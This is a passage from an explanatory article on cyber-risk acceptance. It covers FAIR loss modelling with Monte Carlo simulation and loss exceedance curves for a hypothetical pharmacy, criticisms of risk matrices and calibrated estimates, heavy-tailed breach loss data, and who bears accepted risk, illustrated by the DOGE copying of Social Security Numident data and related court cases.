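| Secondary loss | $600,000 to $8 million |

The analyst must also choose a *distribution*, which describes how likely each value is. For all four ranges, the analyst uses a log-normal distribution, which puts most values toward the lower end and allows a few very large ones. The Open Group recommends it for losses with a "fat tail", meaning a small but real chance of an extreme cost. Neither organization requires a particular distribution, so two analysts could follow the same standard with the same ranges and get different results for the worst years.

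### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying the tops of all the ranges together would give an extreme case that hardly ever occurs, and multiplying the bottoms would be just as unrealistic. *Monte Carlo simulation* avoids this by having a computer generate thousands of possible years at random. For each year, it does the following:

1. It draws a number of attempts and a success rate from their ranges and multiplies them to get that year's expected number of thefts.
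2. It uses the Poisson model to draw the actual number of thefts, which is usually zero.
3. For each theft, it draws a primary loss, then decides with a 50 percent chance whether secondary losses follow. If they do, it draws their size.
4. It adds up the year's losses and records the total.

In one simulated year, the computer might draw 3 attempts and a 6 percent success rate, which gives an expected 0.18 thefts. It might then draw zero thefts and record no loss. In another year, it might draw one theft with a primary loss of $300,000 and a secondary loss of $4.2 million, for a total of $4.5 million. After perhaps 100,000 simulated years, the average annual loss should be close to $380,000, but the analyst can also count how many years were much worse.

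The simulation only combines the analyst's estimates, so any mistakes in them carry through to the result. The Open Group's model also assumes that the factors vary independently. If the criminals who are best at getting in are also best at selling what they steal, thefts will tend to cost more than the simulation predicts.

### How to read a loss exceedance curve

A *loss exceedance curve* displays the simulated years on a graph. The horizontal axis shows an amount of money, and the vertical axis shows the chance of losing more than that amount in a year. The curve falls from left to right, because a loss above $5 million is always less likely than a loss above $1 million. For the pharmacy, points on the curves with and without security keys would be approximately as follows, next to a tolerance that its directors have set:

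| Annual loss greater than | Without keys | With keys | Most the directors will tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 18% | 8% | No limit set |
| $1 million | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| $3 million | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| $5 million | 2% | 0.7% | 1% |
| $10 million | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The second row means that, without the keys, the pharmacy would lose more than $1 million in about 9 of every 100 simulated years, including years with no theft. Once a theft has happened, the chance that the year's loss will exceed $1 million is about one in two.

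Some curves show the chance of exceeding each loss if an attack occurs, rather than the chance of exceeding it in a given year, so readers need to check which kind they have. In an example from ISACA's *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, a ransomware attack would have a 60 percent chance of costing more than $20 million and a 20 percent chance of costing more than $60 million. Treating these as annual chances would greatly overstate the risk unless an attack was almost certain every year. Estimates at the far right of any curve are also less reliable because, according to the security research firm Cyentia, rare events leave few good records.

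### From the curve to a signature

The Open Group separates an organization's tolerance for loss from its *capacity*, which is how much it could lose and stay solvent. The pharmacy might survive a $10 million loss only by selling part of the business, so its directors accept only a very small chance of one. They should set the tolerance before they see the results, since otherwise they could move the limit to fit the curve.

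A manager can then draw the tolerance as a second curve and see where the risk exceeds it. Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* adapts a model by the risk analysts Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen that compares the tolerance curve with curves for the risk before any mitigation and the residual risk. The keys reduce the pharmacy's risk from above its tolerance to below it at every amount for which the directors set a limit.

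Comparing curves can lead to a different decision from comparing averages, because the average loss can be small even if the pharmacy couldn't survive a bad year. If the keys cost $250,000 a year instead of $150,000, they would cost $22,000 a year more than they saved on average. But the risk without them would still be more than the directors tolerate, so the manager would have to buy the keys, find another control, or ask the directors to accept the excess.

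Suppose the manager chooses the keys, which will take three months to install. The manager can sign for the risk that will remain afterwards, but until then the risk exceeds the tolerance, and somebody with authority to exceed it should sign for the interim. The chance of a theft during those three months is about 5 percent. The written acceptance could state:

- the scenario, the ranges and where each estimate came from
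- the chances of losing more than $1 million, $3 million, $5 million and $10 million, next to the tolerance for each
- the date by which staff must be using the keys
- the date on which the acceptance ends, and events that would end it sooner, such as more than seven attempts in a year

An auditor could check every item on this list, but the Internal Revenue Service's template has the official attest that the risk is acceptable without an estimate of its size. FAIR doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. The Open Group says analysts shouldn't use scales that reflect their own risk tolerance, and it expects management to approve the scale.

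Managers can still use a simple label, but it may hide the effect of their decision. On the Open Group's example scale, an average annual loss between $100,000 and $999,999 is "moderate". The pharmacy's risk would be moderate both without the keys, at $380,000, and with them, at $152,000.

A signatory should also know why a risk is low, which even the full curve doesn't show. The Open Group calls a low risk *fragile* if attempts are frequent and a single preventive control is stopping them, and *unstable* if the risk is low only because attempts are rare and nothing would stop one. If the keys were the pharmacy's only real barrier, its risk would be fragile, and a flaw in the keys could suddenly push losses back above the tolerance.

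As in a federal agency, risks that managers accept separately can add up. If the pharmacy accepted ten unrelated risks, each with a 4 percent chance of costing more than $1 million in a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 34 percent. If the directors meant their 5 percent limit to cover the whole company, ten managers who each used all of it would together far exceed it. The company therefore has to combine the simulated losses from every scenario before comparing them with its overall tolerance.

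## How far can quantified loss estimates be trusted?

A FAIR analysis gives the pharmacy's manager a loss figure to compare with the price of security keys. That figure depends on somebody's estimates, so it can be more useful than a rating and still be wrong. Much of the argument for using numbers is that ratings have faults, and those faults are easier to demonstrate than the accuracy of a loss forecast.

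### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

A *risk matrix* is a grid that assigns a rating to each combination of likelihood and impact, like the tables in NIST's guide. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells his example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but an ounce would count as negligible damage, so the frequent leak would rate medium and the weekly leak high. Yet the frequent leak releases 52.5 pounds (840 ounces) a week, more than five times as much as the weekly one.

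This comparison assumes that only the total matters. If 10 pounds at once would poison a stream that could absorb an ounce at a time, the matrix might rank the risks correctly.

Cox's most damaging result concerns risks that become less likely as they become more severe. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that walks through his proof, explains that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix's. For example, suppose a company calls a likelihood high if it is above 50 percent a year and an impact high if it is above $500,000. A risk with two low scores is low, one with a single high score is medium, and one with two is high. Suppose also that the chance of a loss starts at 75 percent and falls by one percentage point for every $10,000 of impact:

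| Impact | Chance in a year | Matrix rating | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 65% | Medium | $65,000 |
| $400,000 | 35% | Low | $140,000 |
| $600,000 | 15% | Medium | $90,000 |

In this pattern, every low-rated risk has an average annual loss above $125,000, and every medium-rated risk has an average annual loss below $125,000. A manager who dealt with medium risks before low ones would always put the smaller average loss first, which choosing at random would do only half the time. Real risks don't fit this pattern exactly, but minor incidents do tend to be more common than disasters.

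Raters can make a matrix even less informative. At Swisscom, a Swiss telecom company, raters used to call nearly every risk "medium", according to Blum and Voicu (2020), in *Case Study*. A high rating drew questions from management, and a low one would make the rater look foolish if something went wrong.

Risk matrices can still promote discussion and help people tell high risks from low ones, according to Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who used data on infections from tainted blood to examine Cox's concern.

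### Are calibrated ranges better?

In eWEEK's *Getting More Precise at Risk Assessment* (2003), Douglas Hubbard said that a scale of 1 to 5 is about as effective as a placebo. He favors ranges from people who have practiced calibration. Ranges are useful partly because they can be checked against actual losses. If an analyst is 90 percent sure that a theft will cost between $150,000 and $820,000 and it costs $2 million, the estimate missed. A rating of "medium" can't be checked this way unless the company has defined the term.

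The wheel exercise shows only whether analysts believe their own ranges. To check whether the ranges are accurate, a trainer can ask for many 90 percent ranges on questions with known answers and count how many contain the true value. Ten questions are too few, because an analyst whose ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time still has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least eight hits. With 50 questions, that analyst would average 30 hits and a well-calibrated one 45, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

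Even analysts who score well on a quiz may not estimate security losses well. They get the quiz answers at once and can learn from their errors, but a lawsuit over stolen records may take years to settle, which delays any check on their loss estimates.

Overconfidence does the most harm at the expensive end of a range. The pharmacy's analyst gave $600,000 to $8 million as the 90 percent range for secondary loss. Suppose the analyst's ranges actually contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. Widening the log-normal distribution to match, without moving its median, has these effects:

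| | If the range is right 90% of the time | If it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average secondary loss | $3 million | $7.2 million |
| Average annual loss without keys | $380,000 | $800,000 |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million in a year | 0.4% | Just under 2% |

The pharmacy should buy the keys in either case. If the analyst was overconfident, the keys would save about twice as much, but the directors would have badly underestimated the chance of a loss that could force them to sell part of the business.

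### Opinions, motives and Swisscom

Critics of FAIR object that most of its inputs are opinions, and that the simulation makes them look more precise than they are. Its defenders can reply that ratings are opinions too, and that a FAIR analysis at least exposes each one to challenge. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* similarly argues for measuring what one can and showing the uncertainty, instead of giving up because data is scarce.

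The reply is less convincing if the analyst wants a particular answer. Suppose the pharmacy's analyst would rather not spend $150,000 on keys. Changing the range for attempts from "2 to 7 a year" to "1 to 5 a year" would lower the average to about 2.5. The keys would then save about $144,000 a year, slightly less than they cost. Both ranges look reasonable, so a manager who saw only the result would have no reason to object.

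Swisscom faced this pressure when it used FAIR, which it adopted after disclosing a large data breach in 2018. By early 2020, the core team consisted of three part-time staff. Laura Voicu, who led the work and co-wrote the published account, said that "risk owners tend to want to push the numbers down", while security leaders try to keep them up. The two sides often settled on a number in between, but such a compromise can resolve the disagreement without making the estimate more accurate.

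Blum and Voicu advise people to argue about the assumptions instead of the totals. They say people can use the model to settle disagreements impartially if everyone understands what went into it. But Swisscom's managers often trusted the team and didn't want the details, so the team gave them a one-page summary with a red, yellow and green dial. Managers could ask for the full analysis, but those who looked only at the dial would not notice if someone had chosen a range to get the answer they wanted. The pharmacy could make this less likely by having somebody with no stake in the purchase set the ranges before anyone knows what the keys cost.

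In one analysis, the Swisscom team and the business side agreed to require a second proof of identity from customers using an online portal. The company already owned the technology and needed only to change a setting. A change this cheap would have been worthwhile under a wide range of estimates, so the decision to make it is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate. The loss figures in the published example are fictional, and Blum and Voicu do not compare any forecast with later losses. In 2020 the company was still preparing to track formal metrics.

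FAIR may have helped Swisscom mainly by changing who accepted the risk. The company had rules on how much risk each executive could accept, but did not formally apply them to security decisions. Under the new program, staff began identifying the executives who would have to cover a loss and, with rare exceptions, made them responsible for accepting the risk.

### Why the average loss is unstable

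Even an analyst with no motive to distort the estimate would find average losses hard to estimate, because cyber losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme events are rare but still frequent enough to have a large effect on the total.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal records, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. They counted records instead of money. Above about 70,000 records, the chance that an event involved at least *V* records followed a power law:

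Pr(size ≥ *V*) = (70,000 / *V*)^0.7

According to this formula, breaches at least ten times as large are about one-fifth as common, so each tenfold range of sizes accounts for about twice as many stolen records as the range below it. If breaches had no upper size limit, the average size would therefore be infinite. A real breach can't expose more records than exist, but the average of any real sample still depends heavily on whether it includes one of the largest breaches.

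Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analyzed 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015 and found no upward trend in their size or number. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted the sizes best. The security company Symantec had reported a 493 percent rise in exposed records in one year. Correcting for one greatly overstated breach reduces that rise to 282 percent. When the researchers simulated breaches with no underlying change, the number of exposed records still rose by 282 percent or more from one year to the next in 17.6 percent of cases.

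Recent insurance figures warrant the same caution. The average claim from US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue at the insurer Chubb rose from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). Chubb attributes the rise partly to lawsuits and interrupted business. That may be right, but a few very large claims can double an average without any lasting change in the risk.

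An unstable average number of records affected does not prove that the average financial loss is equally unstable. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that losses were heavy-tailed but found no distinct pattern linking their size to the number of records affected. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyzed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and concluded that the expected loss was finite.

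Converting breached records into dollar losses adds another uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues tried two cost models, one with a flat cost of $201 per record and one in which the cost grows more slowly than the number of records. For a breach of 10 million records, the flat rate gives about $2 billion and the other model about $440 million. For all US breaches over three years, the flat rate gives $8.9 billion to $179 billion and the other model $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion.

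Two large datasets record losses directly in money. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses publicly reported incidents, and Verizon's study uses nearly 70,000 US insurance claims:

| | Period | Median loss | Average loss | Extreme losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute | 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | 5% above $32 million |
| Verizon | 2019–October 2025 | $83,000 | Not published | 2.5% above $5 million |

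In Cyentia's data, the average loss is 23 times the median. If those losses follow a log-normal distribution, about nine incidents in ten cost less than the average. Verizon's researchers withheld their exact average, saying only that it was in the seven-figure range, because they thought it misrepresented the data. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* gives an average of $4.99 million.

An analyst could therefore defend anything from $83,000 to $14 million as the cost of an incident by citing a well-known report. The reports cover different victims. Minor incidents often stay out of the public record, and Verizon's loss figures exclude costs that policies don't cover and claims for which the insurer neither paid nor reserved any money. Losses also vary with company size. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24 percent of claims from companies with at least $2 billion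 in revenue reached $5 million, compared with 0.7 percent of claims from smaller companies. The pharmacy's analyst should start with businesses of similar size and look at the whole distribution of losses, not only the average.

### When one event causes many losses

FAIR analysts often add up scenarios as if they were unrelated. If the pharmacy's ten risks are unrelated, and each has a 4 percent chance of causing a loss above $1 million in a year, the chance of at least one such loss is about 34 percent and the chance of three or more is only 0.6 percent. If all ten instead depend on the same log-in supplier, and the losses occur only if criminals break into it, the chance of any loss falls to 4 percent, but if one happens, all ten do. The average number of losses is the same in both cases, so a manager who looked only at averages would not notice the difference.

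The same problem affects insurers. They can cover many unrelated fires because only a few policyholders claim in any year, but a flaw in widely used software can produce claims from thousands of customers at once. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes cyber risk as heavy-tailed and tail-dependent (extreme losses tend to occur together), and says that researchers had not yet given insurers a formally proven way to judge which collections of such risks are suitable to pool.

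Failures that affect several organizations at once can be very expensive. Software supply chain incidents made up only 2 percent of the claims in Verizon's study, but the worst 2.5 percent of those incidents exceeded $100 million each. Those figures were the limits of the insurance coverage, so the victims lost more. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* put the median cost of extreme incidents involving several organizations at $90 million.

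Edwards and colleagues also found that the daily number of US breaches varied too much for a Poisson model like the one in the pharmacy's simulation. This may be because breach rates differ between organizations, or because companies choose particular days to announce bad news. The finding doesn't show that thefts at a single pharmacy would cluster, but a Poisson model may understate the variation when events are added up across many organizations.

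Analysts can build some of these connections into a model. In a *Bayesian network*, for example, the probability of each event depends on whether other events have happened. The pharmacy could add a break-in at its log-in supplier as an event that raises the chance of theft in every scenario that relies on that supplier. Analysts would still have to estimate how strong each connection is, often from very few cases.

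### Do the forecasts come true?

In his book on risk management, Hubbard asks whether an organization would know if its risk method didn't work, according to a review by Eight to Late. His question applies to FAIR as much as to a risk matrix. The pharmacy expects one theft every five years. If that forecast is right, the pharmacy has a 37 percent chance of going five years without a theft. If thefts are really twice as frequent, the chance is still 14 percent. The manager could learn little about whether the forecast was right from five years without a theft.

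The pharmacy can check parts of its estimate without waiting for a theft. It expects two to seven attempts a year, so if staff count 15 in the first year, the analyst should revise that range. A large company can also check its forecasts as a group. If it has 100 unrelated scenarios, each with a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year, about ten should happen that year, and 25 would be strong evidence that the forecasts are too low.

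*Back-testing* checks a model against events that were not used to build it. Edwards and colleagues fitted their model to breaches up to September 2014 and simulated the following year 50,000 times. The actual number of exposed records fell within the model's 95 percent interval, even though the year included the theft of 80 million records from the insurer Anthem and the breach at the Office of Personnel Management. But only about 1 percent of the simulations produced breaches as large as those at Anthem and the dating site Ashley Madison in the same year.

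This result supports the general shape of the model, but it comes from a single year, and an outcome can easily fall within a wide interval. The test also covered records nationwide, not one company's financial losses. Insurers are better placed to test forecasts of those losses because they see claims from many policyholders every year.

Even a model that passes such a test can fail later, because attackers adapt. In Cyentia's data, break-ins through public-facing applications rose from under 10 percent of incidents to as much as 38 percent within nine years. The median ransomware loss has risen about twentyfold since 2008. Jack Freund, who wrote a book on FAIR with Jack Jones, says in the same study that risk models must keep pace with such changes. But stolen log-in details, the method in the pharmacy's scenario, remained the most common way in throughout those nine years.

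Regular updates can catch gradual trends, but criminals may react to the pharmacy's own decision. If keys make stolen passwords useless, some criminals may attack a flaw in the pharmacy's online shop instead. Part of the $228,000 that the keys save each year would then reappear as a loss in another scenario, so the analyst should re-estimate the related scenarios before reporting the saving.

### Decisions the numbers can support

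Loss estimates are most reliable for frequent incidents that an organization records itself. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) analyzed 60,767 security incidents at one large organization over more than six years. Most needed a routine response, but a few took orders of magnitude more effort. With that many cases, a manager can plan staffing from the organization's own history, though a few extreme incidents could still require more staff than planned.

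Uncertain loss estimates can also be good enough for choosing between controls. The keys are worthwhile whether the pharmacy would otherwise lose $380,000 or $800,000 a year. Lower estimates of attempts or of secondary losses could reverse that result, so the analyst should check those two factors first. If the answer is still unclear, the manager should not let a difference of a few thousand dollars decide it.

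The estimates give much weaker support for accepting a small chance of ruin. The pharmacy's directors will tolerate a 0.2 percent annual chance of losing more than $10 million, but if overconfidence made just one range too narrow, the true chance could be several times the estimate. No company will see enough of its own disasters to correct such an error. The directors would do better to limit the possible damage, for example by deleting records the pharmacy no longer needs, buying insurance for the largest losses, and making sure one supplier's failure could not stop the whole business.

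## Who bears the risk once someone has accepted it?

The pharmacy's directors know roughly what a theft could cost the company, and they can insure against the worst of it. Their customers would also suffer if criminals copied the prescription records, but the customers did not choose the risk and probably do not know about it. If the directors' loss estimate leaves out harm to customers, it can be accurate for the company and still support the wrong decision.

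Risk acceptance involves three roles. The *decider* chooses to run the risk. The *answerable party* has to justify that choice afterwards to a court, a legislature or a board, and may face a penalty. The *risk bearer* suffers the loss. A shopkeeper who leaves her own stock uninsured fills all three roles, so she has a strong reason to decide carefully. At HealthCare.gov, Marilyn Tavenner signed the authorization, Kathleen Sebelius had to defend it before Congress, and the applicants would have suffered if a criminal had stolen their Social Security numbers.

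NIST tells federal officials to manage risks to individuals, other organizations and the nation as well as to their own agency, but only the agency has someone who signs the authorization. Even the privacy official who reviews authorization packages involving personal data works for the agency. Nobody has to tell the individuals which weaknesses the authorizing official has accepted or ask whether they agree, so an official who accepts a risk of loss to other people is imposing it on them.

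### A loss the organization does not count

Suppose the pharmacy has installed its security keys and now expects 0.08 thefts a year, each costing the company an average of $1.9 million. For $120,000 a year, it could buy a monitoring service that blocks unusually large downloads and would cut thefts to 0.04 a year. Suppose too that each theft costs customers $5 million beyond anything the company repays them, or about $83 for each of the 60,000 people in the database.

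| | Company's losses only | Company's and customers' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per theft | $1.9 million | $6.9 million |
| Annual saving from 0.04 fewer thefts | $76,000 | $276,000 |
| Annual cost of the service | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Net result of buying it | $44,000 loss | $156,000 gain |

A manager who counts only the company's losses will decline the service. The company then saves $44,000 a year, and its customers bear an extra $200,000 a year in expected losses. Counting FAIR's secondary losses narrows this gap only where the customers' harm costs the company money.

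The service breaks even when a theft costs the company $3 million, so the company's decision would change if customers could recover another $1.1 million, or 22 percent of what they lose. But they can't sue over a theft they can't trace. If they could trace only one theft in five to the pharmacy, they would need to recover $5.5 million for each theft they traced, which is more than they lost. Penalties can also be too large. If the company expected a $20 million fine for every theft, it would be willing to pay up to $876,000 a year for a service that prevents only $276,000 of harm.

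Customers' losses are harder to estimate than the company's. An average loss of $83 might mean that most people lose nothing and a few lose their jobs. An analyst can still report outsiders' losses as a separate range, so the manager knows what the company's figure omits.

### "I accept all risks"

A customer who distrusts the pharmacy can go to another one, but almost everyone in the United States has a record at the Social Security Administration (SSA). Its Numident database holds the information people gave when they applied for a Social Security card, including their birth dates, citizenship and parents' names. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to modernize government technology, and its staff gained access to SSA's systems early that year. A federal judge restricted their access in March, and the Supreme Court lifted the restriction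 on 6 June.

Four days later John Solly, a software engineer on the DOGE team, asked career staff about copying the Numident to a separate cloud environment. The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Lawyers for Borges, the agency's chief data officer, sent it to Congress on 26 August. Borges pieced much of the account together afterwards from colleagues' reports and internal records. *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says* (Nehamas, 2025) described some of those records, including emails and memos that the New York Times had reviewed. NPR's *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers* quoted the risk assessment and the final authorization.

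The documents contain a clear internal warning. In mid-June, career security staff rated the request as high risk and wrote that unauthorized access to the Numident would have a "catastrophic impact" on beneficiaries and on the agency's programs. According to the disclosure, they noted that the project had no ATO, that its developers would be able to make the data public, and that they could install services the government had not approved. The staff recommended three conditions:

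- The developers should not use real data.
- They should work with the division that normally manages the agency's cloud.
- They should obtain an ATO.

Joe Cunningham, the acting chief information security officer, wrote that agency policy required the chief information officer to sign before the agency could accept the risk. On 25 June he asked Michael Russo, a senior official aligned with DOGE, to approve the copy, and pointed out that nobody had anonymized the data. Russo replied "Approved" less than half an hour later.

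On 15 July the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, who had also worked for DOGE, signed a provisional authorization to operate. He wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and added, "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation." Russo declined to comment to the Times, and Moghaddassi did not immediately respond.

Moghaddassi held the post that agency policy required. But OMB requires an authorization before a system operates, and NPR reported that the data appears to have moved in late June, about three weeks before the authorization. The sentences that reporters quoted also don't identify the business need or the size of the risk. Borges later heard that the purpose was to improve how the agency exchanges data with other parts of government. That may be worthwhile, but it is hard to judge whether it outweighed a possible catastrophe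 without knowing how likely the catastrophe was or why the project needed real records.

Accepting "all risks" did not commit Moghaddassi to compensating anyone. Borges's lawyers said, "In reality, it is the American people who assume the risk." If criminals obtained the copy, people could face identity theft and lose benefits, and the government might have to issue new Social Security numbers. Borges says he raised the possibility of new numbers with his superiors in August and that one of them acknowledged it.

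The agency disputes most of Borges's conclusions. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano (2025), answered them in a September letter to Senator Mike Crapo, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. Together with the agency's statements to reporters, his letter gives a very different account:

| | Borges | The agency |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the data? | In a cloud environment set up for DOGE-affiliated staff | On a secured server that had long held Numident data; the agency never moved it to a private cloud |
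| Who oversaw it? | Nobody independent of the people using it | Senior career officials administered it, and the security team oversaw them |
| Did staff follow the usual process? | No, they bypassed access rules and ignored the three conditions | Yes |
| Did anyone steal or misuse the data? | He does not allege it | No |

Part of the disagreement may be about words. Solly's request concerned a "virtual private cloud", an isolated section of the cloud space SSA already rented from Amazon, so each side could describe the same place differently. The disagreement about oversight is more substantial. According to the disclosure, an employee in the chief information officer's office told Borges on 11 August that Moghaddassi owned two cloud accounts that the usual division did not manage. Owning an account does not necessarily make someone the system owner in NIST's sense. But if Moghaddassi controlled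 the environment he authorized, he had the conflict of interest that NIST tries to prevent by barring owners from authorizing their own systems.

Bisignano wrote that the acting chief information security officer had examined the allegation and concluded that it was unfounded. He did not mention the July authorization or that the holder of the same post had called the request high risk in June, and he did not say that the documents were false.

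Borges was responsible for the safety of the agency's data but had no part in the decision. His lawyers say that when he asked about the copy, the general counsel's office advised employees not to answer him. Bisignano says two executives interviewed Borges, and that Borges had not taken his concerns to the security staff before August. Borges resigned that month and filed a separate retaliation complaint, according to KIOS's *Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026).

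### What courts and inspectors have found since

On 16 January 2026, government lawyers corrected several statements that SSA officials had made in a lawsuit over DOGE's access. Alethea Anne Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions and retirees' group that had sued, forwarded the correction to the appeals court. In it, the government disclosed that from 7 to 17 March 2025, DOGE team members had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company that SSA had not approved to store its data. The agency could not establish what they had shared or whether Cloudflare still had it. One team member had also searched the Numident on the morning of 24 March, four days after the judge barred such access.

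The lawyers also disclosed that a team member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. SSA had seen no evidence that the group received SSA data. Bisignano (2026) told Crapo in February that the agency had since searched emails and examined the hardware of the people involved, and had still found none.

The January filing does not confirm Borges's main allegation, because it does not mention the June copy or the July authorization. *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, a newsletter from American Oversight, a group that sues for government records, is therefore too broad when it says the filing seems to confirm his allegations. But the filing makes the agency's assurances less convincing. Senators Whitehouse and Wyden (2026) point out that ten days before it, Bisignano had told Congress that nobody had accessed Numident data in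 any unauthorized manner. The agency had also failed to notice the Cloudflare transfers for at least six months, so its failure to detect any misuse of the copy is weak evidence that nobody misused it.

In his February letter, Bisignano emphasized that the acting commissioner and acting chief information officer from early 2025 had left, and that controls had improved within weeks of his arrival on 7 May. He listed an authorization process in which staff assess controls before anyone uses the information. Yet Solly's request, Russo's approval and Moghaddassi's authorization all came after 7 May.

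The people whose records were at stake have had mixed success in court. In April 2026, nine of the 15 judges in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, held that giving unauthorized people access to sensitive personal records is itself an injury, so the person concerned can sue even if nobody misuses the records. Otherwise, the people who bear the risk might have to wait until someone misused their records before they could challenge the decision that exposed them to it.

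A different majority of the same court nevertheless threw out the order restricting DOGE's access. The Supreme Court had suspended that order ten months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm. Courthouse News' *Fourth Circuit bows to Supreme Court in DOGE Social Security data fight* reported that the judges considered themselves bound by the Supreme Court's unexplained decision. Both accounts may be right, since the judges in this majority wrote several opinions.

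The case then returned to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026), which had paused it during the appeal. On 14 April the court issued an order on discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The government objected in the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026), arguing that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team, and that the plaintiffs had sued over the decision to grant access, not over any misuse. The trial judge, Hollander (2026), denied the motion on 26 June in *Order*. If the first argument had succeeded, an agency could have ended a challenge to a risky decision by disbanding the team involved, even if copies of the data still existed.

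Inspectors have not resolved the matter either. In March 2026, SSA's inspector general told Congress that it was reviewing a separate, anonymous complaint about a former DOGE employee, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026). The complainant alleged that the man had claimed to have Social Security databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive. He denies wrongdoing, and the agency and his later employer say they found nothing to support the claim. Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting, reports that GAO was still auditing DOGE's access to Social Security data and had not said when it would publish a report.

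GAO's *DOGE Data Protection* (2026), published on 29 September, covers six other agencies. At four of them, DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but the agencies gave GAO too little information to establish how much access the teams had. The other two agencies did not answer GAO's questions about access. GAO had already found that incomplete controls at a Treasury bureau led to a case in which a DOGE team member did not secure information properly.

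In July, Whitehouse and Wyden were still asking for the results of a review that Bisignano had promised at his confirmation hearing. American Oversight sued in November for emails about the Numident, cloud environments and risk assessments. Sixteen months after Moghaddassi signed, the people in the database had no independent public account of who had used the copy or whether it still existed.

### Returning the loss to the decider

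The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people sue a federal agency that mishandles their records, but they must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and that they suffered actual damages. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), SSA had given transportation investigators records that revealed a pilot's HIV status. The Supreme Court held that he could recover only for proven financial losses, not for mental or emotional distress. For many people, distress is the main harm from a leaked diagnosis. The Fourth Circuit's ruling may help people challenge access before they lose money, but it does not change what they can recover under the act.

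Victims of the OPM breach also sued under the Privacy Act, and in 2022 a judge approved a $63 million settlement. People who could prove a financial loss could claim at least $700. The settlement would have come to about $3 each if divided among everyone affected. The government generally pays such settlements from a central Treasury fund, not from the budget of the agency at fault. A manager who postpones a security upgrade to save money therefore keeps the saving, while taxpayers, including the victims, pay the settlement.

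Contractors face a stronger incentive under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly misrepresents its security to obtain federal money may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had failed to meet security requirements on defense contracts. The government need not wait for a breach, so a contractor may have to pay before anyone is harmed. But the money goes to the government and the whistleblower, not to any people whose data was exposed. The act also punishes deception rather than risk-taking, and a contractor that openly lists a dangerous weakness has not deceived the agency that accepts it.

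Insurance can pay customers' claims, but it also shields the company from the cost of its decisions. If a policy covered everything above the first $400,000 of each theft, the monitoring service would save the pharmacy only $16,000 a year and its insurer $60,000. The insurer could restore the original incentive by reducing the premium by $60,000 if the pharmacy bought the service, but the service would still cost the pharmacy more than it saved. The insurer could change the decision more directly by refusing to cover a pharmacy without the service. This would not work for a federal agency, because the government generally covers its own losses instead of buying insurance.

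Deciders may worry most about personal penalties. The two best-known cases against security chiefs concerned what they disclosed, not the risks they accepted. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign nondisclosure agreements. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Sullivan could have accepted the same weaknesses and told the commission about the theft without committing either crime.

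The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security before and after hackers hid malicious code in its software. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the SEC pursue the claims about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC permanently dropped those claims in November 2025, so no court ruled on whether Brown was liable for the statement.

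These cases give security chiefs a reason to be truthful, but an executive who openly records a reckless decision has less to fear from them than one who conceals a reasonable decision. Holding people liable for recklessly accepting risk would address this, but a security chief who doesn't control the budget might then be held liable for a risk that other executives chose. Staff might also stop writing down weaknesses that a prosecutor could later use against them.

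### Accepting risk on behalf of citizens

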